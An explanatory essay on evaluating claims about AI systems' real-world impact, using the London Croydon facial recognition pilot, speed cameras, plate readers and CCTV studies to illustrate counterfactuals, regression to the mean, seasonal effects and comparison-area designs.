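# How to check deployers' claims about the real-world effects of AI systems

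## What a claim of real-world effect says, and who holds the records

An impact claim is a statement that a system in use changed something in the world by some amount, such as cutting burglaries by a tenth or saving each clerk an hour a day. The deployer is the company or public body that puts an AI system into use, whether or not it also built the system. It usually makes the claim and holds the records that could be used to test it. Testing such claims is called impact evaluation, and researchers in medicine, economics and criminology developed its methods long before anyone applied them to AI. All of the methods start by breaking the claim into its parts, and a police trial in London provides a good example.

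Between October 2025 and March 2026, London's Metropolitan Police ran live facial recognition from cameras on lampposts and other street furniture in the centre of Croydon, a south London borough. The force had previously run it from vans. The software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find, and alerts officers to likely matches. In a May 2026 press release, *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, the force reported that officers had made 173 arrests in 24 operations and that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier. It also reported a 21% fall in violence against women and girls, the largest drop it gave.

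In the 10.5% claim, the outcome is "crime", which presumably means offences that the police recorded. The place is "the area", which the release does not name. The period is six months, compared with the same six months of the previous year. The release also omits the counts, which matter because a fall from 200 offences to 179 is much weaker evidence than a fall from 4,000 to 3,580.

Whether a statement is an impact claim also depends on the verb that links the system to the number. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) used "coincide" to link the pilot to the reduction in crime. The IET, a British engineering institution, wrote on its website that by the force's account the technology "led to" the reduction. The force's own release mentioned the pilot and the reduction together, and quoted Lindsey Chiswick, its lead for facial recognition, as saying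 that the results showed how powerful the tool was. Only the version with "led to" is an impact claim, because "coincide" just reports that crime was lower in one winter than in another.

### The number nobody can count

The effect of a system is the outcome with the system minus the outcome there would have been, in the same place and period, without it:

effect = Y₁ − Y₀

Y₁ is what happened, and Y₀, the counterfactual, is what would have happened without the cameras. Nobody can observe Y₀, because Croydon had the cameras in the winter of 2025–26. Even a police force with a flawless crime database would have to estimate it from something else, perhaps an earlier year or another town. Every design for an impact study is a way of making that estimate.

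The Metropolitan Police compared the pilot with the previous winter. The real counts are missing, so suppose the area had 1,000 offences that winter and 895 during the pilot. If there would have been 1,000 again without the pilot, the effect was 105 fewer offences. If the number would have fallen to 959 anyway, the effect was 64 fewer, or 6.7%. If it would have fallen to 880, the effect was 15 more offences. The press release would contain the same 10.5% figure in all three cases.

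The 959 is based on Croydon Council's announcement, early in 2026, that crime across the borough had fallen by 4.1% in the last year. Subtracting 4.1 from the force's 10.5 would not be a fair comparison, because the council's figure covers the whole borough over a year whose dates it did not give, while the force's covers some smaller area within it over six months. The council's figure does suggest that crime was already falling more widely. The announcement did not mention facial recognition and gave other explanations for the fall. The council had brought back Public Space Protection Orders in the town centre, which give police and council officers extra powers against anti-social behaviour, and was running a task force there with the police. It had also put money into a plan against violence against women and girls, the category in which the force reported its largest fall.

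Using the previous winter as the baseline could also overstate or understate the effect of facial recognition. The force chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot and earlier deployments there had gone well. Places chosen for high crime tend to record less of it later even without intervention (regression to the mean), which would make the cameras look more effective than they were. But the previous winter probably had facial recognition too. Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026), a report by a local news site, describes two years of frequent visits by police vans before the fixed cameras went up. If the vans reduced crime, the comparison understates the effect of facial recognition because it compares two versions of the same treatment. The published figures don't show which error is larger. The release also has no comparison area, which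 would be a similar town centre without the cameras.

The Metropolitan Police's interim release in January, *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon*, made a stronger causal claim. The force wrote that the pilot had "helped drive down crime" by 12% in Fairfield Ward, the electoral district that includes the town centre. If "the area" in the later release is the same ward, and crime the year before was similar in both halves of the winter, then crime fell by about 9% in the second half. If the area is different, the two figures are largely unrelated.

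In January the Metropolitan Police also promised an evaluation "in the coming months", but searches up to early December 2026 found none. By then the force was preparing to put fixed cameras in the West End. When it argued for them in June, it wrote that in Croydon "the results speak for themselves" and then listed the arrests.

### A hundred hours in six months

The figure of one arrest every 35 minutes counts only the time when the cameras were running. At that rate, 173 arrests represent 6,055 minutes, or about 101 hours. October to March has 182 days, or 4,368 hours, so the system was on for roughly 2.3% of the time.

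The force's public log of its operations, the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), supports the arithmetic for the second half of the pilot. From January to March it has 12 entries for North End, the Croydon street with the cameras. They add up to 50 hours 39 minutes and 89 arrests, or one every 34 minutes. (These 89 overlap with the 103 arrests the force had announced on 19 January, which seem to include 19 from two operations earlier that month. Without the overlap the two numbers come to exactly 173.)

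The claimed effect is a 10.5% reduction in crime over six months, but the cameras ran for only 101 hours, about 2.3% of that time. If they prevented offences only while they were on, those hours would have needed about four and a half times the average hourly amount of crime (10.5 divided by 2.3), and the cameras would have had to stop all of it. Shopping hours are no doubt busier than the middle of the night, but it is hard to believe that the cameras stopped all crime while they were on. So if the 10.5% was a real effect, most of it came from something that lasted after the officers went home.

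The pilot could plausibly have reduced crime by putting offenders in prison or by deterring them. Officers stopped one man on 16 January, and the next day he was serving a four-month sentence, so he could not steal from shops in Croydon while he was in prison. Other offenders may have kept away from a street with visible cameras because they didn't know when the cameras were live. Either effect could matter, since a small number of prolific offenders can account for a lot of recorded crime. Both can be checked, for instance by looking at how often the arrested people had been offending before, but the force published nothing of that kind. It did report that 61% of the offences linked to the arrests had taken place in Croydon, and took this as a sign that the pilot kept hotspots safe. But that figure covers past offences, 39% of which were committed elsewhere, and an arrest benefits the area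 by preventing later ones.

It is also unclear what counts as "the system". The cameras ran only when officers were on the ground, and specialist teams and neighbourhood police attended every operation. A visible group of officers on a high street may well deter crime without any software. The claim could therefore be about the effect of the whole operation, for which the counterfactual is an ordinary day in Croydon, or about what facial recognition added, for which the counterfactual is the same officers on the same street for the same hours with the cameras off. A police chief deciding whether to buy the software needs to know what facial recognition added, and the published figures don't show this.

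### Arrests and crimes

The two headline numbers are also different kinds of measure. Arrests, like alerts and faces scanned, are an activity measure, a count of what the system or its users did. Recorded crime is an outcome measure, a count of what the system is supposed to change. Deployers have activity measures to hand because the system generates them as it runs, and they often use them in place of outcome measures. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) bases its claim that the technology is making London safer on 962 arrests in a year. According to Inside Croydon's *Croydon MP promises new laws for Live Facial Recognition* (2026), by November 2026 the force was citing more than 3,000 arrests over two years to support the same claim, without giving figures for convictions.

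Arrests can increase without any improvement in safety. The number of arrests depends on how many wanted people walk past, how long the watchlist is (about 17,000 names for most of the Croydon operations in early 2026) and how many officers are there to respond.

This gap is older than the Croydon pilot. Yeung and Li (2025), in *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’*, reviewed the trials that police forces in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice held between 2016 and 2020. They distinguish functional performance (whether the software matches faces correctly) from operational effectiveness (whether using it achieves something worthwhile). The Berlin and Nice trials used volunteers and mostly tested the matching. Police in London and South Wales searched for real suspects, so their trials could in principle have produced evidence of operational effectiveness.

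In ten London operations the cameras scanned about 18,260 faces, but officers approached people only 27 times, confirmed ten matches and made nine arrests. The force had set no threshold for success in advance. It also varied the watchlist from 42 to 2,401 names between operations, partly to test the effect of size, which made the results hard to compare. The stated aim was always to find wanted people, but it was accompanied by claims about disrupting and deterring crime, for which nobody collected evidence. Some officers took it as a sign of success when people avoided the cameras, though people may do that simply for privacy. One deployment was at a shopping centre, although according to local intelligence the worst concentration of offences was some distance away.

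South Wales Police named crime prevention among the things it was testing. The Cardiff University researchers who evaluated its trials reported that they could not quantify the technology's effect, if any, on crime prevention. The trials were not set up in a way that could reveal an effect, so this finding does not show that there was none.

Yeung and Li are harsher about the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which the Metropolitan Police had commissioned to study the London trials. The laboratory concluded that the technology would help make London safer, a conclusion whose basis they call "methodologically indefensible". They also use the statistician David Spiegelhalter's comparison with drug testing. Nearly all published evaluations of medical and policing algorithms measure only accuracy on stored data, which corresponds to the first phase of testing a drug.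 Very few reach the third phase, which would test whether using the algorithm does more good than harm.

The force answered some of this in Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits*. A spokesperson accepted that the early testing had been limited, but said that deployments had become more successful with experience and that the force had moved them to crime hotspots at the end of 2023. The arrest figures support the claim of greater success, since the early London operations averaged about one arrest each and the Croydon ones about seven. The spokesperson offered no new evidence on crime prevention.

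The police can make a good case for facial recognition that does not depend on crime falling. Courts expect the warrants they issue and the conditions they set on sex offenders to be enforced. In Croydon, officers arrested a man wanted for a rape reported in November and a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years, and 37 of the arrests were for breaches of court-imposed conditions. A victim benefits when their attacker comes before a judge, even if the crime rate in Fairfield Ward doesn't change. Most of the arrests do not appear to have been frivolous. Of the 249 people arrested in Croydon through facial recognition between the start of 2024 and January 2026, 193 had been charged or cautioned. On this view, arresting a wanted person is an outcome, and the force would make a stronger case by citing these arrests than by citing the 10.5%.

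But the claim then needs its own counterfactual, an estimate of how many of the 173 the police would have arrested anyway, and how much later. The woman who had been missing for two decades would very probably have stayed missing that winter. Detectives were presumably already looking for the rape suspect, and might have found him in a week or in a year. The force states that facial recognition finds people much faster than methods such as door-to-door enquiries. This is the right sort of comparison, but the force gave no figures for it. A full account would also subtract the arrests the same officers would have made on other duties during those hours, but the release does not include the number of officers.

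### The records a check needs

Whichever outcome one settles on, a check needs three kinds of record.

The treatment record shows where, when and for whom the system was switched on. The deployer nearly always holds it, and often nobody else does. The Metropolitan Police deserves some credit for its public log, which gives the date, place, duration, alerts, arrests and estimated number of faces for each operation. But it lists durations without clock times, so an outsider cannot tell which of that day's offences happened during an operation. It also does not distinguish fixed cameras from vans. Some entries have date errors that can spoil an analysis if nobody catches them. For example, an operation in Wardour Street is dated 2025, and one in North Finchley has a March date among the June entries.

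Surrey Police, a neighbouring force, keep a fuller register. They record start and end times, and list arrests and other outcomes that followed from an alert separately from those that did not, so a reader can begin to distinguish what the software contributed from what officers did without it. In Epsom on 12 March 2026, the cameras scanned about 16,000 faces in a little over two hours and produced no alerts, while officers at the scene dealt with one person over drugs.

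The outcome measure comes from the outcome record, and who holds that record depends on the subject. Police forces hold crime reports, hospitals and insurers hold injury records, and employers hold their staff's finished work. Ideally, the holder has no stake in the answer, but in Croydon the same police force deployed the cameras, logged the operations and recorded the crimes.

The third kind of record is of exposure, meaning how much opportunity there was for the outcome to occur, such as hours of operation, miles driven, patients seen or people walking past. Exposure supplies the denominator, and the choice of denominator can make the same result look very different. The Croydon pilot's result can be correctly reported as one arrest per 35 minutes of operation, one per 2,700 faces scanned, or just under one per day over the six months. Deployers usually hold the exposure figures for their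 own systems; a car company, for example, knows how far its cars have driven. The figures for everybody else have to come from a government survey or some other outside source.

Even complete records do not guarantee a fair comparison. If clock times were added to the log, comparing crime on North End on days with and without an operation would still partly compare weekdays with weekends, because 11 of the 12 operations from January to March fell on a Wednesday, Thursday or Friday. This is an example of bias, which is error that pushes an estimate in a particular direction and does not shrink as the data grow.

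Chance is a separate problem. Researchers express it with a confidence interval, a range around the estimate calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. With the made-up counts from before, 1,000 offences falling to 895, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 2% to one of about 18%. If 200 of the 1,000 were offences against women and girls and these fell by 21%, to 158, the interval for that category runs from about 3% to 36%. Percentage changes vary more by chance in small categories, so the biggest drop in any category is likely to be partly due to chance. Both ranges assume that offences happen independently of one another, which makes them too narrow when one shoplifter can account for dozens. Larger counts would narrow the ranges but wouldn't remove the effects of choosing a hotspot or of the new protection orders.

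## Why before-and-after figures mislead

For Croydon, the Metropolitan Police compared one winter with the winter before. This before-and-after comparison uses the earlier count as the counterfactual. It is one of the easiest study designs to carry out, because the earlier count is usually in the same database as the later one. But it gives the right answer only if the count would have stayed the same without the system, and often it would not have. Researchers in Britain argued for years about this problem with speed cameras, and the debate produced good evidence of how large the error can be. Speed cameras are not AI, but public bodies put them in thousands of places with bad crash records, much as the Metropolitan Police put facial recognition in a crime hotspot.

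### Regression to the mean

Suppose a council counts the injury collisions at several hundred similar junctions. Each junction has a long-run rate, the yearly number of collisions it would average over many years if nothing about it changed. The count in any one year varies around that rate by chance, since something as minor as a wet evening can affect whether a collision happens. If the council puts cameras at the junctions with the highest counts, it will pick some that are dangerous, some that had a bad year, and many that are a bit of both. The chosen junctions are just as dangerous the next year, but they are unlikely to have as much bad luck overall, so their total collisions tend to fall even if the cameras have no effect.

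Road safety researchers estimate the size of this fall with a method called empirical Bayes, which combines a site's own count with the counts at similar sites (the reference population). The usual version makes two assumptions. One is that yearly counts at a single site vary as independent events would, following a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (a measure of spread) equals the mean. The other is that the long-run rates of the similar sites follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers, with mean μ and shape φ. The variance of those rates is μ²/φ, so a large φ means that the sites are much alike. For a site that recorded y collisions,

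expected next count = wμ + (1 − w)y, with w = φ/(φ + μ)

The weight w is the share of the variation in counts between sites that comes from chance. With μ = 20 and φ = 10, chance contributes a variance of 20 and real differences between the junctions contribute 20²/10 = 40, so w is 20/60, or one third. A junction that recorded 40 collisions is 20 above the average, and a third of that excess should disappear without any intervention. The expected next count is ⅓ × 20 + ⅔ × 40 = 33.3, a fall of 17%. A council that had put a camera there could truthfully report that fall even if the camera had no effect.

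A longer baseline shrinks the error because good and bad years partly cancel out. If the 40 is a yearly average over n years, the weight w becomes φ/(φ + nμ). Over three years, w is 1/7 and the expected next count is 37.1, a fall of 7%. Over ten years, the fall is about 2%, but the road may have changed so much by then that its early counts are of little use. The error is also smaller where counts are large, which is another reason to want the missing numbers from Croydon.

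Regression to the mean is absent, on average, if nobody used recent counts to choose the sites. A council that put cameras at every junction, or chose junctions at random, would have lucky and unlucky ones in the usual proportions. Regression to the mean is also absent if the baseline excludes the years that led to the choice. Transport Scotland, the Scottish government's transport agency, therefore describes the ideal baseline as the three years after the decision to install a camera. It adds that this rarely happens, presumably because few officials are willing to wait three years before acting on a road they have judged dangerous.

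### What remained of the speed camera effect

Britain's first speed cameras came into use in 1992, and a national programme greatly increased their number between 2001 and 2005. Local partnerships of police forces, highway authorities and courts chose the sites. To qualify, a site normally needed a minimum number of injury collisions, and of people killed or seriously injured, in recent years. Those years often overlapped heavily with the baseline years that evaluators later used.

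In June 2004, the government cited in Parliament a 40% reduction in deaths and serious injuries at camera sites (Hansard, 2004). The evaluation behind that figure did not allow for regression to the mean, and critics objected. A further evaluation in 2005, by PA Consulting and University College London, used data from more than 4,000 sites and put the fall at 42% for people killed or seriously injured and 22% for injury collisions. The researchers conceded that both figures included some regression to the mean, according to Local Transport Today's *Cameras 'do save lives'* (2010).

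An appendix to the 2005 evaluation estimated how much regression to the mean had exaggerated the apparent effect of speed cameras. Linda Mountain and Mike Maher, two academics who had studied cameras on 30 mph roads, applied the empirical Bayes method to the 216 urban sites for which partnerships had supplied enough data. *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010), a review for the RAC Foundation, a motoring charity, gives the results. At fixed cameras, fatal and serious collisions were 38.9% below the baseline after adjusting for the national trend, and 23.5% below after also adjusting for regression to the mean. At mobile sites, where a camera is present only some of the time, the second adjustment reduced the estimated fall from 51.6% to 17.6%.

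The difference is larger than it looks, because the two percentages have different denominators. For every 100 serious collisions that the baseline predicted at the mobile sites, 48.4 occurred. If that is 17.6% below what would have happened without cameras, then 58.7 collisions would have happened without them. So about 41 of the 52-collision drop from the baseline, or four fifths, would have occurred anyway. At the fixed cameras, the share was about half. For injury collisions of all severities it was smaller, as expected with larger counts.

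Allsop thought that these estimates went too far, partly because the 216 sites were a poor sample. Two thirds of the fixed-camera sites were in Staffordshire, where the main analysis had found a 5% rise in deaths and serious injuries at camera sites. He also objected to the choice of μ. Mountain and Maher had used all classified roads with 30 or 40 mph limits in six counties as their reference population, adjusting for traffic, length and minor junctions. But engineers and police officers had picked the camera sites partly for a history of speed-related collisions, so the roads they chose from were probably more dangerous than the average road. If μ is too low, the formula counts real danger as bad luck. In the example above, raising μ from 20 to 30 cuts the expected fall from 17% to 6%. Mountain and Maher replied that speeding at the camera sites was not unusual for such roads, which answers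 only part of the objection.

One way to check the estimate without choosing a reference population is to look further back. Four partnerships gave Allsop their counts of serious casualties or collisions for both the baseline period and the three years before it. The earlier total was 757. Nationally, such numbers were falling by about 3.5% a year, so the baseline total should have been about 681, but it was 910. On these figures, which do not represent the whole country, the baseline was about a third too high and would need to be cut by a quarter. Some of the excess could have been a real deterioration at those sites, but most of it was probably bad luck.

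Speed provides another check, because it is much less subject to chance than collisions are. Average speeds fell by 5.3 mph at fixed sites and by 1.0 to 1.4 mph at mobile ones. Research on many kinds of road suggests that the number of people killed or seriously injured varies with roughly the cube of average speed. At fixed urban sites speeds fell by about 16%, which would imply a 41% reduction, since 0.84³ is 0.59. The table compares the results for people killed or seriously injured.

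| Type of site | Fall after allowing for trend and season | Same, with the baseline cut by a quarter | Fall expected from lower speeds | Allsop's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, urban | 46.8% | 29.1% | 41% | 35–40% |
| Fixed, rural | 62.4% | 49.9% | 22% | 30–50% |
| Mobile, urban | 34.9% | 13.2% | 10% | 15–30% |
| Mobile, rural | 33.8% | 11.7% | 6% | 15–30% |

Allsop makes clear that the last column is a judgement, not a calculation, and the statistical uncertainty is wider than the ranges. The ranges are also fairly high for mobile cameras, for which both checks give lower figures. A sceptic could reasonably settle on about 30% for fixed urban cameras and 10% for mobile urban ones. Still, every column shows a reduction, and the fall in speeds is a good reason to believe it was real. Allsop put the benefit at about 1,000 fewer people killed or seriously injured in the year to March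 2004. The headline exaggerated an effect that probably existed, most of all for mobile cameras.

Campaigners against speed cameras continued to argue that regression to the mean explained much of the claimed benefit. One of them, the engineer Dave Finney, proposed dividing each site's history into four periods so that the baseline excludes the years that led to the site's selection. In 2013 the Department for Transport's head of statistics called the basic framework "straightforward and logical" in a letter to another critic, Idris Francis. According to Local Transport Today's *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts*, Allsop had used a similar method that year and still found that fixed cameras reduced injury collisions. By then the two sides largely agreed on the method but still disagreed about the cameras' effect.

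The method needs long records, but these often exist. For example, *Assessing the effectiveness of present and potential enforcement strategies* (Fawcett, Matthews and Hewett, 2025) used collision data going back to 2000 for 50 mobile camera sites in North Yorkshire. The method also needs care with dates. Understanding Uncertainty, a website about statistics, criticised a later analysis that credited cameras with a 27% reduction in fatal and serious collisions. The baseline in that analysis left out the three years before each camera but included the year of installation, so it could have included some of the unusually bad months that had prompted the cameras.

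### A general trend

Even a site not chosen for its bad record can improve simply because casualties are falling everywhere. At 3.5% a year, serious casualties fall by 10% in three years and by 30% in ten, so an older baseline makes any intervention look more effective. The 2005 evaluation corrected for this properly by using casualty figures for all the roads in each police area to adjust the number expected at the camera sites.

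Transport for London, which runs the capital's main roads, claimed a 58% fall in casualties at its camera sites, but Local Transport Today's *If we want safer roads we need higher standards* pointed out that casualties had fallen by about as much across London. The article's author had discussed an analysis of London's cameras with the agency's staff in October 2014. When the agency's managing director of surface transport answered criticism of the cameras, he cited the national evaluation from 2005 instead.

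The correction is to apply the percentage change elsewhere to the baseline and compare the result with what happened at the sites. For 100 casualties in the baseline, a 58% fall across London would leave 42. The camera sites had 42, so the apparent effect is zero.

The cameras may still have reduced casualties. A West London trial that began in 1992 with cameras at 21 sites found fewer casualties both at the cameras and across the wider road network. In early surveys, drivers who slowed down on roads with cameras reported slowing down on similar roads too. If London's cameras made people drive more slowly everywhere, the London-wide trend includes part of their effect, and correcting for that trend removes too much. But the 58% fall across London had many causes, including safer cars, and the agency's figure gave no way to separate them.

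### The season

Crime and collisions also vary with the time of year. Suppose a city has 120 violent offences every July and August and 90 every November and December. If it introduces a measure at the start of November and uses the summer as its baseline, it will show a 25% fall even if the measure had no effect. Comparing the same months in different years removes most of this error, and the Croydon comparison was sound in that respect. For short operations on scattered dates, researchers generally have to adjust for the season in a statistical model, and the choice of model can greatly affect the result.

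Over two months, police in Buffalo, New York, set up 60 roadblocks at 45 places with a lot of crime, for 90 minutes at a time. They used automatic plate readers, which are cameras with software that reads the number plates of passing cars and looks them up in a list of wanted vehicles, and stopped only the vehicles the readers flagged. *A quasi-experimental evaluation using roadblocks and automatic license plate readers* (Wheeler and Phillips, 2018) improved on a plain before-and-after comparison by matching 328 street segments and intersections at or near the roadblocks with 328 others that had similar earlier crime, accidents and demographics.

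They compared average changes in the two groups and found ten fewer violent crimes across all the roadblock locations over the two months. They then used a regression model with fixed effects, which compares each street with itself over time, and the results suggested an increase in crime. *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, describes this second analysis as an adjustment for seasonal patterns and notes that it showed increases in both violent and non-violent crime.

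The season probably doesn't fully explain the reversal. The matched streets went through the same months as the streets with roadblocks, so a seasonal pattern common to both should largely have cancelled out even in the simple comparison. The models also differed in other ways. For example, Wheeler and Phillips had to leave out of each regression the streets where the event being studied had never occurred. And ten crimes across 328 places is about one for every 33, so few that a reasonable change in method can turn a decrease into an increase. The result for traffic accidents was more encouraging, with a 20% fall in the fixed-effects model, but it also depended on the method. The Evidence-Based Policing Matrix's *Micro Places* page, part of an online database of policing research, classes the study's findings as mixed and inconclusive. They don't show that the roadblocks caused crime, but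 a department that had run only the simple comparison could have announced a reduction.

### Another measure at the same time

The last of these errors is the hardest to correct by calculation. If two programmes start in the same month, a before-and-after comparison measures their combined effect, and neither a longer baseline nor a more careful seasonal adjustment will separate the two.

Britain's speed camera programme largely avoided this problem because one of its rules allowed a new camera only where there was no other obvious way to make that stretch of road safer. The rule wasn't written to help evaluators, but it meant they didn't have to separate the effect of a camera from that of another change, such as a new roundabout.

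Atlantic City, New Jersey, lies on a barrier island, and its police used a grant to put fixed license plate readers on every road in and out. Shjarback and Sarkos (2025) studied what followed in *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader Technology*. (Sarkos was the city's police chief, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General.) They used an interrupted time series, in which researchers fit a line to the counts before the start date, extend it past that date, and measure how far the later counts depart from it. This accounts for a steady trend, and for the season if the model includes it. Violent crime as a whole did not fall, but shootings, car thefts and property crime did.

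Reason Foundation reports, however, that the city had begun a separate programme against crime in the same month that the cameras went live, and that the study had no comparison area. An interrupted time series can show that something changed around a given date, but not which of two things that began then caused the change. One of the study's authors later wrote in City Journal, a policy magazine, that the design could not rule out other explanations.

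The fall in car theft is more believable as an effect of the cameras than the falls in shootings and property crime. Most kinds of crime were falling across the United States at the time, so the national trend could account for part of the fall in those two. Car theft was an exception to that trend, and it is also the crime that plate readers should affect most directly. But the cameras provided only 61% of the intended hours of coverage, and over two years the department recorded just 72 vehicle stops after an alert, or three a month. If the plate readers did reduce car theft, they must have done it mostly by deterring thieves or helping detectives. The fall in shootings could also have had other causes. In November 2020 the city had set up an anti-violence unit, which worked with young people caught up in street feuds. Two years later, BreakingAC's *Atlantic City's anti-violence unit finds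 its success in what doesn't happen* reported that the mayor cited a dip in homicides as proof that the unit worked. Whether or not this was the programme that began alongside the cameras, two projects can easily be credited with the same fall.

Comparing places that adopted a system with places that did not can help rule out some other explanations. Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams compared 216 American police agencies that had installed fixed plate readers with about 1,800 that had not, and wrote in City Journal in 2026 that car thefts fell by about 11% relative to the comparison group. A national trend cannot easily explain that difference, because it would have affected both groups, but a local campaign still could. Mourtgos and Adams note that departments often buy the cameras as part of a wider push against car theft, and police began solving a larger share of car thefts a few months before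 the recorded activation dates.

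## Comparison areas and displaced crime: the CCTV studies

Researchers can estimate how crime in a place with a new system (the target area) would have changed without it by measuring the change in a similar place that doesn't have the system (the comparison area). The two areas can have different amounts of crime, but the estimate is accurate only if crime would have changed by about the same percentage in both had neither had the system.

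Criminologists have used this design many times to study closed-circuit television (CCTV), which sends pictures from cameras to a control room or recorder. Few of these systems used AI, but evaluating them raises the same problems as evaluating facial recognition cameras.

Gill and Spriggs (2005), in *Assessing the impact of CCTV*, evaluated 14 camera systems in England for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. They looked for comparison areas with a similar population, layout and mix of crime, and with no CCTV or no recent change in it. They found suitable areas for only seven of the systems, because some city centres had no equivalent and almost every town centre and hospital was expanding its cameras. For most of the other systems, they used the surrounding police division instead. A study of the Croydon pilot would have similar difficulty finding a comparison area, because the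 Metropolitan Police also use facial recognition in other parts of London.

It helps if the same police force covers both the CCTV area and the comparison area. During the evaluation, the Home Office changed its rules for counting offences, and recorded crime jumped across one of the divisions. A comparison area under the same force would show the same jump, so the jump would cancel out.

A new crime-prevention measure in the comparison area can also distort the result. In a place Gill and Spriggs call Borough Town, recorded shoplifting rose significantly in the target area relative to the comparison area. They thought the most likely reason was that a new radio network among shops in the comparison area had driven shoplifters to the streets with cameras. An evaluator who looked only at the crime counts would have concluded that the cameras increased shoplifting.

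### The relative effect size

Reviews of CCTV usually express each result as a relative effect size (RES), calculated from four counts:

RES = (target before × comparison after) / (target after × comparison before)

Suppose crimes fall from 500 to 400 in the target area and from 1,000 to 950 in the comparison area. The RES is (500 × 950) / (400 × 1,000), or 1.19. Based on the comparison area's 5% fall, the target area would have had 475 crimes without cameras, which is 1.19 times the 400 it had. An RES above 1 means the target area did better than the comparison area. The estimated reduction is 1 − 1/RES, or 16% here.

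Researchers usually calculate the uncertainty by adding the reciprocals of the four counts, which gives the variance of the logarithm of the RES. In the example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.01 to 1.39. It excludes 1, so researchers would call the result statistically significant.

But, like the intervals in the Croydon example, this one is too narrow if offences are not independent. If they were independent, the variance of their counts would equal the mean, whereas real crime counts usually vary more than that (overdispersion). Gill and Spriggs found the variance was 1.4 times the mean across the main types of crime. They considered this close enough to 1 and did not adjust their results for individual offences. In the example, a ratio of 1.4 would widen the interval to between 0.98 and 1.43, and the result would no longer be significant.

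Another source of error is that crime in two town centres will drift apart over time even if neither has cameras. With one target area and one comparison area, researchers can't tell from the four counts how much of the difference is due to this drift.

The estimated effect also depends on the comparison area. On a housing estate that Gill and Spriggs call Eastcap, the RES was 1.03 against a matched area and 0.90 against the police division. The first figure suggests that the cameras cut crime by 3% and the second that they raised it by 11%, although both confidence intervals include 1. Gill and Spriggs thought the difference was small, and noted that the division sometimes followed the target area's earlier crime trend more closely than the matched area did.

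### Forty years of camera studies

The largest review is by Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, who pooled 76 evaluations. Each had to have counts from before and after the cameras in both a target and a comparison area, with at least 20 crimes in each. The table gives some of the results, as reported by Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023), in *CCTV Toolkit technical report*. The last column is 1 − 1/RES. (Gaffney and colleagues use a less direct conversion and put the overall reduction at 10.1%.)

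| Evaluations | RES | 95% interval | Reduction in crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (76) | 1.14 | 1.07–1.22 | 12% |
| Car parks (8) | 1.59 | 1.05–2.39 | 37% |
| United Kingdom (34) | 1.26 | 1.12–1.41 | 21% |
| Actively monitored cameras (54) | 1.17 | 1.08–1.27 | 15% |
| Passive cameras | 1.02 | 0.95–1.08 | 2% |
| Cameras alone (36) | 1.08 | 0.99–1.18 | 8% |
| Cameras with several other measures (14) | 1.51 | 1.22–1.88 | 34% |
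| Vehicle crime (23) | 1.16 | 1.02–1.34 | 14% |
| Violent crime (29) | 1.05 | 0.95–1.16 | 5% |

In active monitoring, someone watches the pictures live, while passive cameras only record. Piza and colleagues also found a significant reduction in residential areas. *Surveillance cameras and crime* (Alexandrie, 2017) reports that an earlier review in the same series had found a significant effect only in car parks. The 24 American evaluations in Piza and colleagues' review showed no significant effect overall, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary.

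Piza and colleagues recommend against using CCTV on its own, but their results don't clearly show that cities should watch their cameras live and combine them with other measures. The groups of evaluations overlap heavily. Of the 14 evaluations that combined cameras with several other measures, 12 were British, as were six of the eight in car parks and at least 30 of the 54 with active monitoring. None of the evaluations of passive cameras was British. The apparent advantage of live monitoring could therefore partly reflect something else about British schemes. Where a scheme also included better lighting, fences and security guards, its RES measures their combined effect with the cameras.

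The results also differ a great deal between schemes. Gaffney and colleagues report an I² of 86.4%, which is the estimated share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain. The 12% average is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the next scheme.

The designs of the underlying studies are a bigger weakness. Piza and colleagues acknowledge an earlier finding that more than 55% of studies of public surveillance lacked a comparable comparison area. Their entry rule was meant to exclude such studies, but a study could satisfy it with one poorly matched area. They combined randomised and non-randomised studies, and they checked for publication bias but did not otherwise assess each study's risk of bias. Gaffney and colleagues consider the review the best evidence available but rate it "low" on a standard checklist for reviews, which seems fair. The review makes it likely that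 cameras reduce some crime in some places, but the precise-looking interval around 1.14 doesn't include the errors that poor comparison areas introduce.

### Thirteen schemes in England

Gill and Spriggs evaluated systems from a £170 million government programme that paid for 684 CCTV projects. Home Office officials chose which systems to evaluate, and did not choose at random. Police crime figures were available for 13 systems, usually for a year before and a year after the cameras went live. Crime fell in six target areas and rose in seven. Only two of the 13 areas did significantly better than their comparison areas.

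One of the two was City Outskirts, a mixed area with homes, a park, an industrial site and a hospital. Crime there fell by 28%, compared with 1% in the police division, so the RES was 0.99/0.72, or 1.38. But crime had been unusually high in the year before the cameras, so regression to the mean probably explains some of the fall. The area also got better street lighting at about the time crime dropped. Gill and Spriggs did not think they could safely credit the result to CCTV.

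The other was Hawkeye, a system of 600 cameras in about 60 station car parks in and north of London. Vehicle crime fell by 73%, declining steadily as more of the car parks got working cameras. The operators also repaired fences and made other security improvements, but mostly after crime was already low. Crime fell by 80% in the car parks with the most crime per parking space and by 37% in those with the least. Gill and Spriggs sorted the car parks by their crime in the year before installation, so regression to the mean would produce some of that difference. It is a much weaker explanation for the 73% fall across all the car parks. The comparison was with vehicle crime recorded by the railway police across England, which is not a close match, but the effect was so large that a better match would probably not have changed the conclusion.

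Without Hawkeye, the average RES was 1.02 (interval 0.88 to 1.16). When Gill and Spriggs weighted the more precise results more heavily and left out one scheme with a large, unexplained rise in crime, the average was 0.96 (interval 0.88 to 1.04). The later review's RES of 1.14 is inside the first interval but outside the second, so whether the two studies disagree depends on which average one uses.

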